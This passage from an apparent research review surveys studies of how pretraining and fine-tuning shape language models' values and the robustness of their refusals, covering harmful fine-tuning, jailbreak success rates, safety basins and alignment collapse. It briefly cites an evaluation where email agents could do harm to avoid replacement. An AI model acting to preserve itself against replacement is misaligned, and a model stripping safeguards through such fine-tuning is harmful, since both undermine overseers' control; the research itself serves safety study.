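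The GLM model with the 2% of contrary examples also endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before, so the fine-tuning changed its choices but not its stated values. Most of these results come from a single seed in a simple fictional setting. A preference about trading crews, learned in midtraining, may also be much easier to displace than habits picked up throughout pretraining.

### Some methods overwrite more than others

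The same pretrained model can acquire different values from different post-training data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions. They asked the models for their opinions on subjects such as immigration. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Later preference optimisation usually changed little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their result doesn't show how much of a model's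 values come from pretraining.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closer to the experiment needed to test for a basin of attraction, with many starting points and further training that pushes the model by varying amounts. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, and fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures running from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's, the Democratic share then ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the copy. They trained each copy again on each of the eleven mixtures, using several methods.

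After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, each copy's starting point hardly mattered. All eleven copies became balanced when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. The starting point mattered much more with direct preference optimisation, where balanced data left the copies close to where they had been and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. On some paths that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture could bring certain copies to balance.

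Liu and colleagues point out a property of GRPO that may explain this. The method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model gives the same answer every time, the scores are equal and there is almost nothing to reinforce. A completely one-sided model would then be close to a fixed point of training, however much the reward favoured the other side.

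This is a problem for the AI Futures argument that reinforcement learning will do most of the overwriting, because here imitation overwrote the starting preferences most reliably. The comparison is limited because those preferences came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining and concerned political opinions rather than safety.

### Adding robustness to an ordinary model

Maini and colleagues found that a safety-pretrained model kept its refusals far better than an ordinary one when trained on school mathematics. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an ordinary model could acquire that robustness after pretraining. They used Maini and colleagues' released safety-pretrained model as the teacher and SmolLM2-1.7B, which had standard pretraining, as the student.

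They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. At each position, the student gives a probability p(v) to each possible next token v, and the teacher gives a probability q(v). The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v)/q(v) )

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. If the student moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.14. The training therefore penalises the student heavily for harmful continuations to which the teacher assigns very low probability, at the points the student's own output reaches. This loss made up 70% of the total, and ordinary instruction training made up the other 30%, to preserve the student's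 general ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems Maini and colleagues had used. The table shows average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests, along with accuracy on four tests of general ability before the mathematics training.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model, after post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
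| Ordinary model, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary model, distilled on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary model, distilled on the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary model, distilled from a safety-post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

Distillation on the student's own answers removed more than half of the damage that fine-tuning did to the ordinary model, without reducing general ability. Given the last two rows, extra training alone is unlikely to explain this result. The student needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and practice on its own answers. The method also helped larger models from another family. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was 11.6% instead of 18.7% for a 3-billion-weight Llama model, and 11.9% instead of 16.7% for an 8-billion-weight one.

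So a model that starts from an ordinary checkpoint need not have fragile refusals. But the student remained less robust than its teacher, especially against hostile training. When the researchers replaced 20% of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, the distilled student did no better than the model with ordinary safety post-training, while the safety-pretrained model still had an attack success rate of only 23.2%. The student's robustness also came originally from pretraining, since the student learned it from a teacher that had gained it that way.

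### Differences that survive

If later training decides how a model behaves, models given identical post-training should behave alike, but in the studies by Tice, Minder and their colleagues they did not. Defenders of this view can reply that the post-training was too light or did not address the behaviour in question. In the tilted double well, the starting point matters only when the push is weak, because a strong enough push leaves a single minimum.

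The study of model spec midtraining by Li and colleagues is a clear example of training that did not address the behaviour. They midtrained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different explanations for the same taste in cheese. The first copy's documents attributed it to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations to prefer, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese conversations fitted both values equally well, so training on them did not favour either value.

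The same researchers also trained Qwen models on different numbers of examples of good conduct, from 1,250 to 80,000, and tested them as email agents that could do harm to avoid replacement. Models with the midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same standard. But when the examples included reasoning, Qwen3-32B without midtraining eventually caught up, and both versions came close to zero misalignment.

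The view predicts this, but two models with scores near zero may not be equally safe. The distilled students of Shang and colleagues had almost identical scores before the mathematics training and very different ones after it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) applies a similar test to two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues released, one with the midtraining and one without. After further training on harmless data, the midtrained model had lost much less of its good behaviour. The comparison used a single seed, but it suggests that heavy post-training can hide a difference between starting points without removing it.

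## The view that tiny differences decide

Developers don't choose how a chip rounds the last digit of a sum, and few care which batch of examples comes first. If these details can change the outcome of fine-tuning, two companies could start from the same checkpoint, use the same data and still end up with models that are not equally safe. The nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds is a mild example. Ly and Gong make the much stronger claim that in some networks, the outcome stays unpredictable no matter how precisely one fixes the starting weights.

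### Riddling in a network with four weights

Ly and Gong's smallest network has two neurons with two weights each. If the neurons start with identical weights, every update changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. The states with identical neurons therefore form an invariant surface, which is the first condition for a riddled basin. A second invariant surface consists of states where one neuron's weights are exactly the negatives of the other's. Depending on where training starts, the weights either approach one of these surfaces or grow without bound.

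The learning rate determines whether the basins are riddled. At 0.1 they are not, at 1 some regions are riddled and others are solid, and at 2.7 the basins are completely riddled. The motion on the surface of identical neurons is then chaotic, and some of the repeating orbits within it push nearby states away, towards the other surface or infinity.

To measure the uncertainty exponent, Ly and Gong chose starting points equally far from the two surfaces and made a slightly altered copy of each. They trained 10,000 such pairs for each size of alteration and counted how often the two members of a pair ended up in different places. The exponent was 0.080, so halving the chance of a wrong forecast requires knowing the starting weights 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800, times more precisely. They also derived a near-zero exponent for this network mathematically, so the evidence for riddling is strongest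 here.

### Half a million deep networks

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 deep networks to look for the same behaviour. Most of the detailed results come from VGG-12, a twelve-layer image classifier, which they shrank to 12,036 weights so they could train it many thousands of times. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and deliberately made half the training labels wrong, which made the task harder and the networks settle faster.

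The researchers kept the batches in a fixed order and ran the key tests on ordinary processors, which repeat a calculation exactly, unlike the graphics chips developers normally use. This left nothing random in the training.

Ly and Gong sorted the outcomes by which neurons' weights shrank almost to zero during training, and counted each possible set of these neurons as a separate destination. A neuron whose weights are all exactly zero stays that way as training continues. On one flat slice through weight space, a grid of 255 by 255 starting points led to 1,772 destinations.

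They next picked one point on the slice, scattered 1,000 starting points in a small box around it, and recorded how often two of them reached different destinations. Shrinking the box barely changed how often this happened, and the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002. When they altered copies of the network by flipping the last bit of one weight, the smallest change a computer can represent, two copies reached different destinations 47.7% of the time. The trained networks' test accuracy also varied about as much after one-bit flips as between new random starts.

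Networks that reach different solutions can still make nearly the same predictions. Two VGG-12 networks from neighbouring starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of images, and that share also stopped falling as the starting points moved closer together. Apart from the few starts that collapsed to zero, the networks on the grid averaged 97.6% accuracy. So a single-bit difference often changed which neurons survived but changed few of the network's predictions.

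### Smaller steps make training reproducible

The unpredictability depends on the learning rate in deep networks too. When Ly and Gong trained VGG-12 on correctly labelled digits, neighbouring networks disagreed on 3.5% of images at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.4% at 0.001. In most of their set-ups, though not with the correctly labelled digits, the best-performing learning rate also made the outcome irreproducible, so a developer would have to give up some performance to get repeatable results.

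The tests on BERT are the most relevant to fine-tuning because they started from trained rather than random weights. Ly and Gong fine-tuned a pretrained BERT to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, then used its final state as the reference point for their altered copies. At a nearly optimal learning rate, 0.00005, the models in a pair disagreed on 27% of reviews on average. Making their starting points ten billion times closer did not reduce the disagreement. At a learning rate 500 times lower, they disagreed on 0.1%.

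A pretrained start therefore does not guarantee a reproducible result. But a 27% disagreement rate is surprisingly high for a task with two possible answers. When two models disagree about a review, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate must be at least 13.5%. Some of the disagreement may come from runs that trained badly, which a developer would notice and discard.

### What remains conjecture

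Ly and Gong call riddling a "candidate organizing principle" for deep networks, and their evidence supports little more than that. They proved riddling only for the network with four weights. For VGG-12, they found a near-zero exponent and finely mixed destinations, as riddling would produce. For BERT, their only evidence is disagreement between models, which they acknowledge does not measure the geometry of basins. They could not identify BERT's destinations because nobody has a complete list of a transformer's invariant surfaces.

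Long-lasting chaos could produce similar numbers without riddled basins. If the gap between two runs doubles every ten steps, making the initial gap ten billion times smaller delays their separation by only about 330 steps. If training stays chaotic for thousands of steps before it settles, the outcome will look equally unpredictable for both initial gaps, even if the basin boundaries are thin. Ly and Gong also expected the map to change if they trained VGG-12 for more than 30 passes through the data, so the destinations were not entirely settled.

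Their theory predicts that removing a network's symmetries, which riddling depends on, should make training more reproducible even at the same learning rate. Testing this could distinguish riddling from ordinary instability. Earlier work found that removing symmetries reduces the influence of the starting weights, but nobody has mapped the resulting basins.

### Perturb and retrain

Kwok and colleagues tested sensitivity in a way that works for larger networks, because it does not require a list of destinations. Their procedure has five steps:

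1. Choose the starting weights, which can be random or come from a pretrained checkpoint.
2. Train the network for a chosen number of steps.
3. Copy it and add noise to the copy. The size of the noise is a percentage of the size of the network's weights at random initialisation.
4. Train the original and the copy to the end on the same batches in the same order, with every other random choice fixed as well.
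5. Compare the two networks, mainly by the loss barrier between them and the distance between their weights.

Without the noise, the two networks come out identical. The researchers used two kinds of noise, one in a random direction and one that imitated a single extra training step on a different batch.

They first applied the procedure to a small image classifier that started from random weights. Noise of 0.01% at the beginning of training produced a large barrier. They then reduced the noise until it affected only one weight in about a million, a change well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, and a barrier still appeared. They called this sensitivity the butterfly effect.

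The sensitivity faded quickly. The same noise had much less effect when added after 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only noise of about 10% produced any barrier. Using a wider and shallower network or raising the learning rate more slowly at the start improved stability, but even both changes together did not remove the early sensitivity. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers either, which suggests that the two networks had learned different functions.

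These results support the view that tiny differences decide, but only for the first moments of training from random weights. They also fit simple chaos less well than the name suggests, because neither the barriers nor the distances between weights grew exponentially during training, the way small gaps do in a chaotic system. In a riddled basin, sensitivity can fade closer to the attractor, where the holes can take up less room, but it can't vanish. An experiment that finds no barrier after a few small perturbations therefore can't rule out rare holes.

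The main reason to expect pretraining to reduce the effect of small differences is that fine-tuning starts long after the early stage of training, when networks are most sensitive. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. For example, they pretrained a larger classifier on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the ten-class CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late pretraining checkpoint, noise of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier.

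The weights of the two copies still moved apart. After fine-tuning, the copies were 39.4 units apart with 0.001% noise and 40.4 units apart with 1% noise, so a thousandfold increase in the initial difference hardly changed the final one. Fine-tuning greatly magnified even the smaller difference, but it left both copies in the same low-loss basin. Such a result could look like extreme sensitivity or complete stability, depending on whether someone measured only the weights or only the barrier.

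### Sensitive moments in language-model training

In language models, how much a tiny change is amplified depends strongly on the stage of training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and made tiny changes to it at different points. They continued training the altered and unaltered copies on the same batches. They did the same with OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, starting from its released checkpoint. The table shows how the copies compared after 1,000 more steps.

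| | Small model, changed at step 2,000 | Small model, changed at step 4,000 | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where the most probable next token differed | about 27% | 1–1.5% | 2.3% |
| Generated texts that stayed identical | 0% | 75% | 63.6% |
| Multiple-choice answers that stayed the same | 87% | 99% | about 99% |

The average loss of the copies hardly differed in any of these cases. Liu and colleagues explain that many predictions are near-ties, so a small change can swap the first and second choices while barely affecting the loss. Generation magnifies the effect, because one different token changes the context for every later token. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice that the model's answers had changed.

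The learning rate accounts for much of the difference between the two moments. Across ten checkpoints of the small model, it had a correlation of 0.984 with how far apart the copies' updates ended up, compared with 0.640 for a sensitivity score the researchers designed for the purpose. The learning rate falls during pretraining, so copies diverge less at later checkpoints partly because the steps are smaller. Damping the training at the most sensitive moments cut the share of changed predictions 200 steps later from 35.7% to 0.83%, but raised the loss by 0.11.

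Changing the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights. That memory is therefore part of the dynamical system's state, and two runs with identical weights can take different next steps if their memories differ. In fine-tuning, this matters mostly when someone resumes an interrupted run, because a new run usually starts with an empty memory.

### Would longer pretraining make fine-tuning more predictable?

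The path-dependence hypothesis, which alignment researchers discussed in 2022, is broader than the claim about tiny accidents because it covers any detail of training. In one version, models fall into distinct groups early in training, perhaps one honest and one deceptive. Further training undoes a small push away from a group, but a large enough push moves the model permanently into the other group. If so, safety checks midway through training would be informative and early corrections would last, but two laboratories might need exactly the same methods to get equally safe models.

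This picture of a marble in a double valley conflicts with riddling. In a riddled basin, even the smallest nudge has some chance of tipping the model into another basin, so small nudges may not fade. The experiments by Kwok and colleagues fit the valley picture better once training is under way. So do the BERT models of Juneja and colleagues that moved closer to the centre of their group during fine-tuning.

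A conjecture from 2023 holds that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less path dependent. On this view, a heavily pretrained model has one set of features that stands out as useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning run uses it. A model still far from convergence, the point where more training would barely improve it, has several competing sets, and which one a run uses depends on chance. The main evidence was that fine-tuned copies of BERT split into groups, while copies of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, did not. Pretraining of large language models typically stops well short of convergence, so the conjecture implies that fine-tuning them should be strongly path dependent.

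Kwok and colleagues' results on image classifiers agree with this, since later checkpoints gave smaller barriers than earlier ones. For language models they found cases of the opposite. They used MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with published checkpoints, and fine-tuned it from the checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers:

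- In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose with pretraining, from 84% to 89% to 91%.
- In RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 64%, 64% and 66%.

The models pretrained longest were therefore the most accurate on both tasks and the most easily pushed into different low-loss regions. The researchers suggest that the last checkpoint had fitted its pretraining text too closely. They point to its lower accuracy on these tasks before fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because all three checkpoints scored close to chance at that stage.

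Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, each for 5,000 steps on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Later checkpoints again led to higher barriers. The problem may not be limited to language, since an image transformer with an extra round of training had barriers about ten times higher than a model of the same size without it. All these fine-tuning results are averages of only two runs, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

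### Overtrained models

A different kind of experiment also suggests that long pretraining can make a model fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it saw more text. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

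They then looked for the cause in small models of 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first the gains from more pretraining outweighed the growing damage, but past a certain point more pretraining made the altered models worse.

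Springer and colleagues measured how much skill one model lost, while Kwok and colleagues measured how far two models separated. A fragile model could lose its skills in the same way on every run, so the first effect doesn't guarantee the second. But we would expect both effects if later checkpoints sit in narrower valleys, where a step of a given size changes the loss more.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) give an explanation of this kind in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They call the steepest curvature of the loss around a model its "sharpness". In a valley with L(x) = hx²/2, the sharpness is h, and each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and h = 15, each step carries the marble past the bottom but leaves it half as far away, so it settles. With h = 25, each step leaves it one and a half times as far away, so it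 eventually leaves the valley. The marble settles only if h is below 2/η, which here is 20.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises this limit and lets the model settle into sharper valleys. Fine-tuning with larger steps then disturbs the model more. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates. Among runs that reached the same training loss on the same data, those with higher learning rates had lost more of the model's general skills, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the pretrained model.

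The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Language model training uses optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, so the simple limit does not apply directly. Lowering the learning rate also does not obviously explain the behaviour of Springer and colleagues' small models. Their learning rates all fell to zero however long pretraining lasted, although a longer run does spend more steps at low rates.

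The fragility of a late checkpoint also depends partly on how the developer moves from pretraining to fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually replaces the pretraining loss with the fine-tuning loss, instead of making the usual abrupt switch. This reduced the damage from overtraining in OLMo-1B, as did mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

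### What is left of the conjecture

Pretraining makes later training less sensitive to small random differences. Fine-tuning a trained network is far more reproducible than training from random weights, and in image classifiers longer pretraining made it more reproducible still. But the conjecture also implies that language models become steadily more predictable to fine-tune as they approach convergence, and the MultiBERT and OLMo results contradict this. These results are better evidence than the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa because they compare checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

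Step size seems to predict whether fine-tuning runs agree better than closeness to convergence does. Ly and Gong made BERT's fine-tuning reproducible by lowering the learning rate, without changing the length of pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that sensitivity closely followed the learning rate, and Rofin and colleagues found that smaller steps kept models closer to where they started. A revised conjecture might be that fine-tuning runs agree when their steps are small enough for the checkpoint's sharpness. Longer pretraining could then help or hurt, depending on how sharp it leaves the model and on the developer's learning rate. An experimenter could test this by repeating the perturb-and-retrain procedure from early and late checkpoints, with the learning rate scaled to the sharpness of each.

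None of the perturbation experiments measured safety, but research on refusals suggests that chance differences matter more in pretraining than in post-training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models from one pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks whatever the post-training seed, while models from separate runs on the same data differed much more, even when the runs shared a seed. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning current language models is mostly a matter of luck. It also brings the view that tiny differences decide closer to the view that pretraining decides, because a chance difference early in pretraining can become a lasting property of the checkpoint.

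## Does a model stay safe while its weights stay close to the aligned ones?

Fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only a short way from its starting checkpoint, but even a very short move in the wrong direction can remove most of an aligned model's refusals. Limiting that distance therefore does not guarantee safety, and small accidents of training may matter. Experiments with random noise seem to support the idea that models near an aligned one are also safe, but fine-tuning does not move weights at random.

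### Adding noise to an aligned model

In 2024, Peng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of four open chat models and counted refusals. Layers differ in the size of their weights, so noise that barely affects one layer can swamp another. The researchers therefore scaled the noise separately for each layer. If θᵢ is the list of weights in layer *i* and dᵢ is a list of random numbers of the same length, the altered weights are

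θᵢ + α ‖θᵢ‖ dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

The bars denote the length of a list, treated as a vector in weight space. With α = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The researchers varied α from −0.5 to 0.5.

With small changes to the weights, the attack success rate stayed near zero. Past a certain distance, it rose almost in a single step. This flat region with a steep edge is the safety basin. All four models had one, though the basins differed in depth and width, and the 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version. The same shape appeared when a judge model replaced the search for refusal phrases.

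Weights close to the aligned ones can be safer than the aligned weights themselves. Four of six known jailbreak prompts worked against LLaMA2-7B-chat, but some copies of the model with slightly altered weights resisted them much better than the original.

Beyond the edge, the models failed in two ways. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2-7B-chat solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but also complied with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = −0.5 and 0.5, it produced gibberish. The search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the outermost part of the curve partly reflects the model's inability to produce coherent text. Peng and colleagues found that the text stayed fluent up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the change at the edge is a real loss of refusals.

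### A score for the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues condensed each curve into a score called VISAGE. If S(α) is the attack success rate in per cent, then

VISAGE = average of [ 100 − S(α) ], for α between −0.5 and 0.5 with S(α) < 100

They averaged the result over three random directions. For example, attack success rates of 0, 0, 20 and 60 at four points would give a score of 80. The condition at the end excludes points where every attack succeeds. Taken literally, this means that a model whose attack success rate jumps straight from 0 to 100 scores 100 whether the jump is at 0.1 or 0.4, so VISAGE measures the basin's depth more than its width.

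The researchers proposed that a higher score before fine-tuning means a safer model afterwards. They tested this on LLaMA2-7B-chat, which scored 85.3, and Vicuna-7B, which scored 73.3. After the lightest harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 85.2% for LLaMA2-7B-chat and 89.2% for Vicuna-7B. After the heaviest, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. LLaMA2-7B-chat had the lower rate both times, as predicted, but both models had lost nearly all their refusals.

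Two models are weak evidence for a predictor, since a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. Vicuna also started with the higher attack success rate (2.5% against 0.2%), so an ordinary safety test would have ranked them in the same order. A second table in the same paper lists Vicuna's score as 77.4, which narrows the gap between the two models by about a third.

Later work has treated the VISAGE score as better established than this. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a general correlation between VISAGE and resistance to harmful fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE to compare versions of a Qwen model after fine-tuning, with scores of 21.1 for plain LoRA and 56.1 for its own method. Those scores measure how well the finished models tolerate noise, so they can't show whether a score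 from before fine-tuning predicts what fine-tuning will do.

The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that chat models usually run with and users don't see. When Peng and colleagues removed it from an early Mistral model, the score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, although the weights at the centre of the basin were the same.

### Why capabilities seemed to have no basin

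Peng and colleagues thought the basin was specific to safety. They tested altered copies of LLaMA2 on multiple-choice questions about algebra, history and foreign policy, and the scores changed gradually as the noise grew. The algebra score had a peak at α = 0.2, some way from the original weights.

Chen and colleagues also found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They added an independent random number of typical size σ to each weight. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 without noise and 0.86 at σ = 0.002. It then fell to 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

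They attribute the disagreement to the scoring. They marked each answer the model wrote as a pass or a fail, while Peng and colleagues, by their account, scored the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and always gives the more probable reply. As noise lowers the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.6, the model still refuses and passes, but the loss on the refusal rises smoothly from 0.01 to 0.51. Once the probability drops below 0.5, the model complies and fails. The two groups also used different models and scaled the noise differently, so scoring may not be the whole explanation.

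The basin's floor can therefore stay flat while the model's safety margin shrinks. In the example, the models at 0.99 and 0.6 both refuse every time, but the second is much closer to complying.

Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a threshold. Noise at σ = 0.01 changed which words were most probable in copies of Qwen2.5-7B, so the copies worded their refusals differently from the original, but they still refused.

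### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues call the surface along random directions the "most-case" landscape because almost all directions give much the same curve. To check this, they sampled many directions and used a standard statistical bound on the share that were flat. They report 99% confidence that, at σ = 0.01, more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged.

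The noise levels in the paper are not very consistent. In its raw results, the safety score stays constant only up to a noise level of 0.001, and the model has lost its coding ability by 0.006, well below the noise level used in the test. The existence of a flat region is therefore better supported than its exact size.

For the "worst-case" landscape, the researchers searched for the direction that did the most damage. Along that direction, every capability was gone at the smallest distance they plotted.

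Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Moving the weights from Qwen2.5-7B toward its official long-context version had much the same effect as moving them in a random direction. Toward a copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the model stayed safe over a shorter distance. Toward a copy trained on harmful data, it quickly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept its mathematics and coding abilities.

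High-dimensional geometry explains how a model can tolerate large random changes to its weights but be damaged by much smaller changes from fine-tuning. A random step of length *r* in *n* dimensions moves about r/√n along any one chosen direction. For 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000. Adding noise with σ = 0.003 to each weight therefore moves the model 251 units in total but only about 0.003 units along a direction that controls refusals. Fine-tuning that moves the weights directly along such a direction can do far more damage with a total move of less than one unit.

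Chen and colleagues measured how far several kinds of training had moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change to the aligned Qwen2.5-7B | Distance in weight space |
|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| To the base checkpoint, before post-training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
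| Short fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |

They take these distances as evidence that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves earlier abilities. But by this measure the harmful run is also inside the basin, and so is the base checkpoint, which predates the post-training that taught the model to refuse. We therefore can't infer much about a model's safety from its distance to the aligned weights without also knowing the direction.

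They also computed directions from the code examples that Betley and colleagues had used to produce emergent misalignment. The model stayed safe over a much narrower range along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code direction, but it kept its general knowledge equally well along both. This doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment, because the test counted refusals, and Betley and colleagues' models typically still refused harmful requests.

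### A guarantee that covers every direction

Chen and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage that fine-tuning in any direction can do. It applies to a smoothed score, S̄(θ), which is the average score of many copies of a model whose weights carry random noise of size σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, then

S̄(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹( S̄(θ) ) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The noisy copies form a cloud around the weights. The bound holds because if the centre of the cloud moves by much less than σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so their average scores cannot differ much.

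Suppose σ is 0.003 and the noisy copies refuse 90% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.001, the bound guarantees a refusal rate of at least 83%. The guarantee falls to 61% at 0.003 and 2% at 0.01. Even the shortest run in the table moved the weights by 0.071, so the bound guarantees nothing for any of the runs. The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the size of the basin, but the basin would have to be many times larger to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

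The guarantee also applies only if the developer adds noise to the fine-tuned weights before using the model, so it does not cover the noise-free model that a developer would normally release.

Training a model to tolerate noise in its weights may still be useful. Chen and colleagues pretrained a model with 127 million weights while adding noise to the weights at every step. When they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, its loss on the kind of text it was pretrained on rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained without the noise. This is evidence that a wider basin reduces forgetting, but the experiment measured text prediction in a very small model and did not test refusals.

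In the same experiment, the basin widened as pretraining went on. But in the study of overtrained models by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, noise did more damage the longer a small model had been pretrained. So it isn't clear that a later checkpoint has a wider basin.

### How curvature can bend benign training

Chen and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) challenges that kind of reasoning. It argues that fine-tuning can start at right angles to every direction that matters for safety and still curve into one.

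They measure damage by how much less probable the model makes the ideal answers to safety-related prompts. Near the aligned weights, the damage from a small move Δ is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ

The Fisher information matrix F records how strongly the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. The argument has three conditions:

- Low-rank sensitivity: only a few directions have a large effect on safety.
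- Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning step has almost no component along those directions.
- Curvature coupling: the slope of the fine-tuning loss changes along the path in a way that turns later steps towards them.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even when its first step does not. Suppose fine-tuning minimises L(x, y) = −x − xy from the starting point (0, 0), and the damage to safety is y²/2. At the start, the loss slopes only in the x direction, so checking the first step would reveal no threat to safety. But as x grows, the term −xy creates a slope in the y direction too. After a short time *t*, x is about t and y is about t²/2. The damage is therefore about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

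The general derivation follows the same steps. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and ∇g is the matrix of its rates of change, a model that follows the slope continuously moves by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + smaller terms

The second condition means that the term in *t* has almost no component along the sensitive directions. The third means that the term in *t*² does have one, with strength γ. Damage grows with the square of the movement along those directions, so it grows as the fourth power of time, with a factor of γ²/8. Only a sixteenth of the damage occurs in the first half of the time, so a smooth process could look like a sudden failure.

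Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety under these conditions as inevitable, but they assume the coupling γ and never measure it. Measuring it for a large model would take too much computing. They also assume that the starting model answers every safety-related prompt ideally, though an appendix relaxes this. If the first step is only approximately at right angles to the sensitive directions, with a component of up to ε, their lower bound on the drift is roughly γt²/2 − εt. This bound is positive only after t = 2ε/γ, so the law can't hold from the start.

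As written, the proof also does not establish the fourth-power law, because its formula for damage leaves out an error that can grow as the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to *t*, so the error can be of order *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. The proof would work if damage depended only on movement along the sensitive directions, as it does in the example with two weights.

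The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions do dominate the model's sensitivity on safety data in Qwen and LLaMA models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, measured how far the weights had moved along those directions, and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

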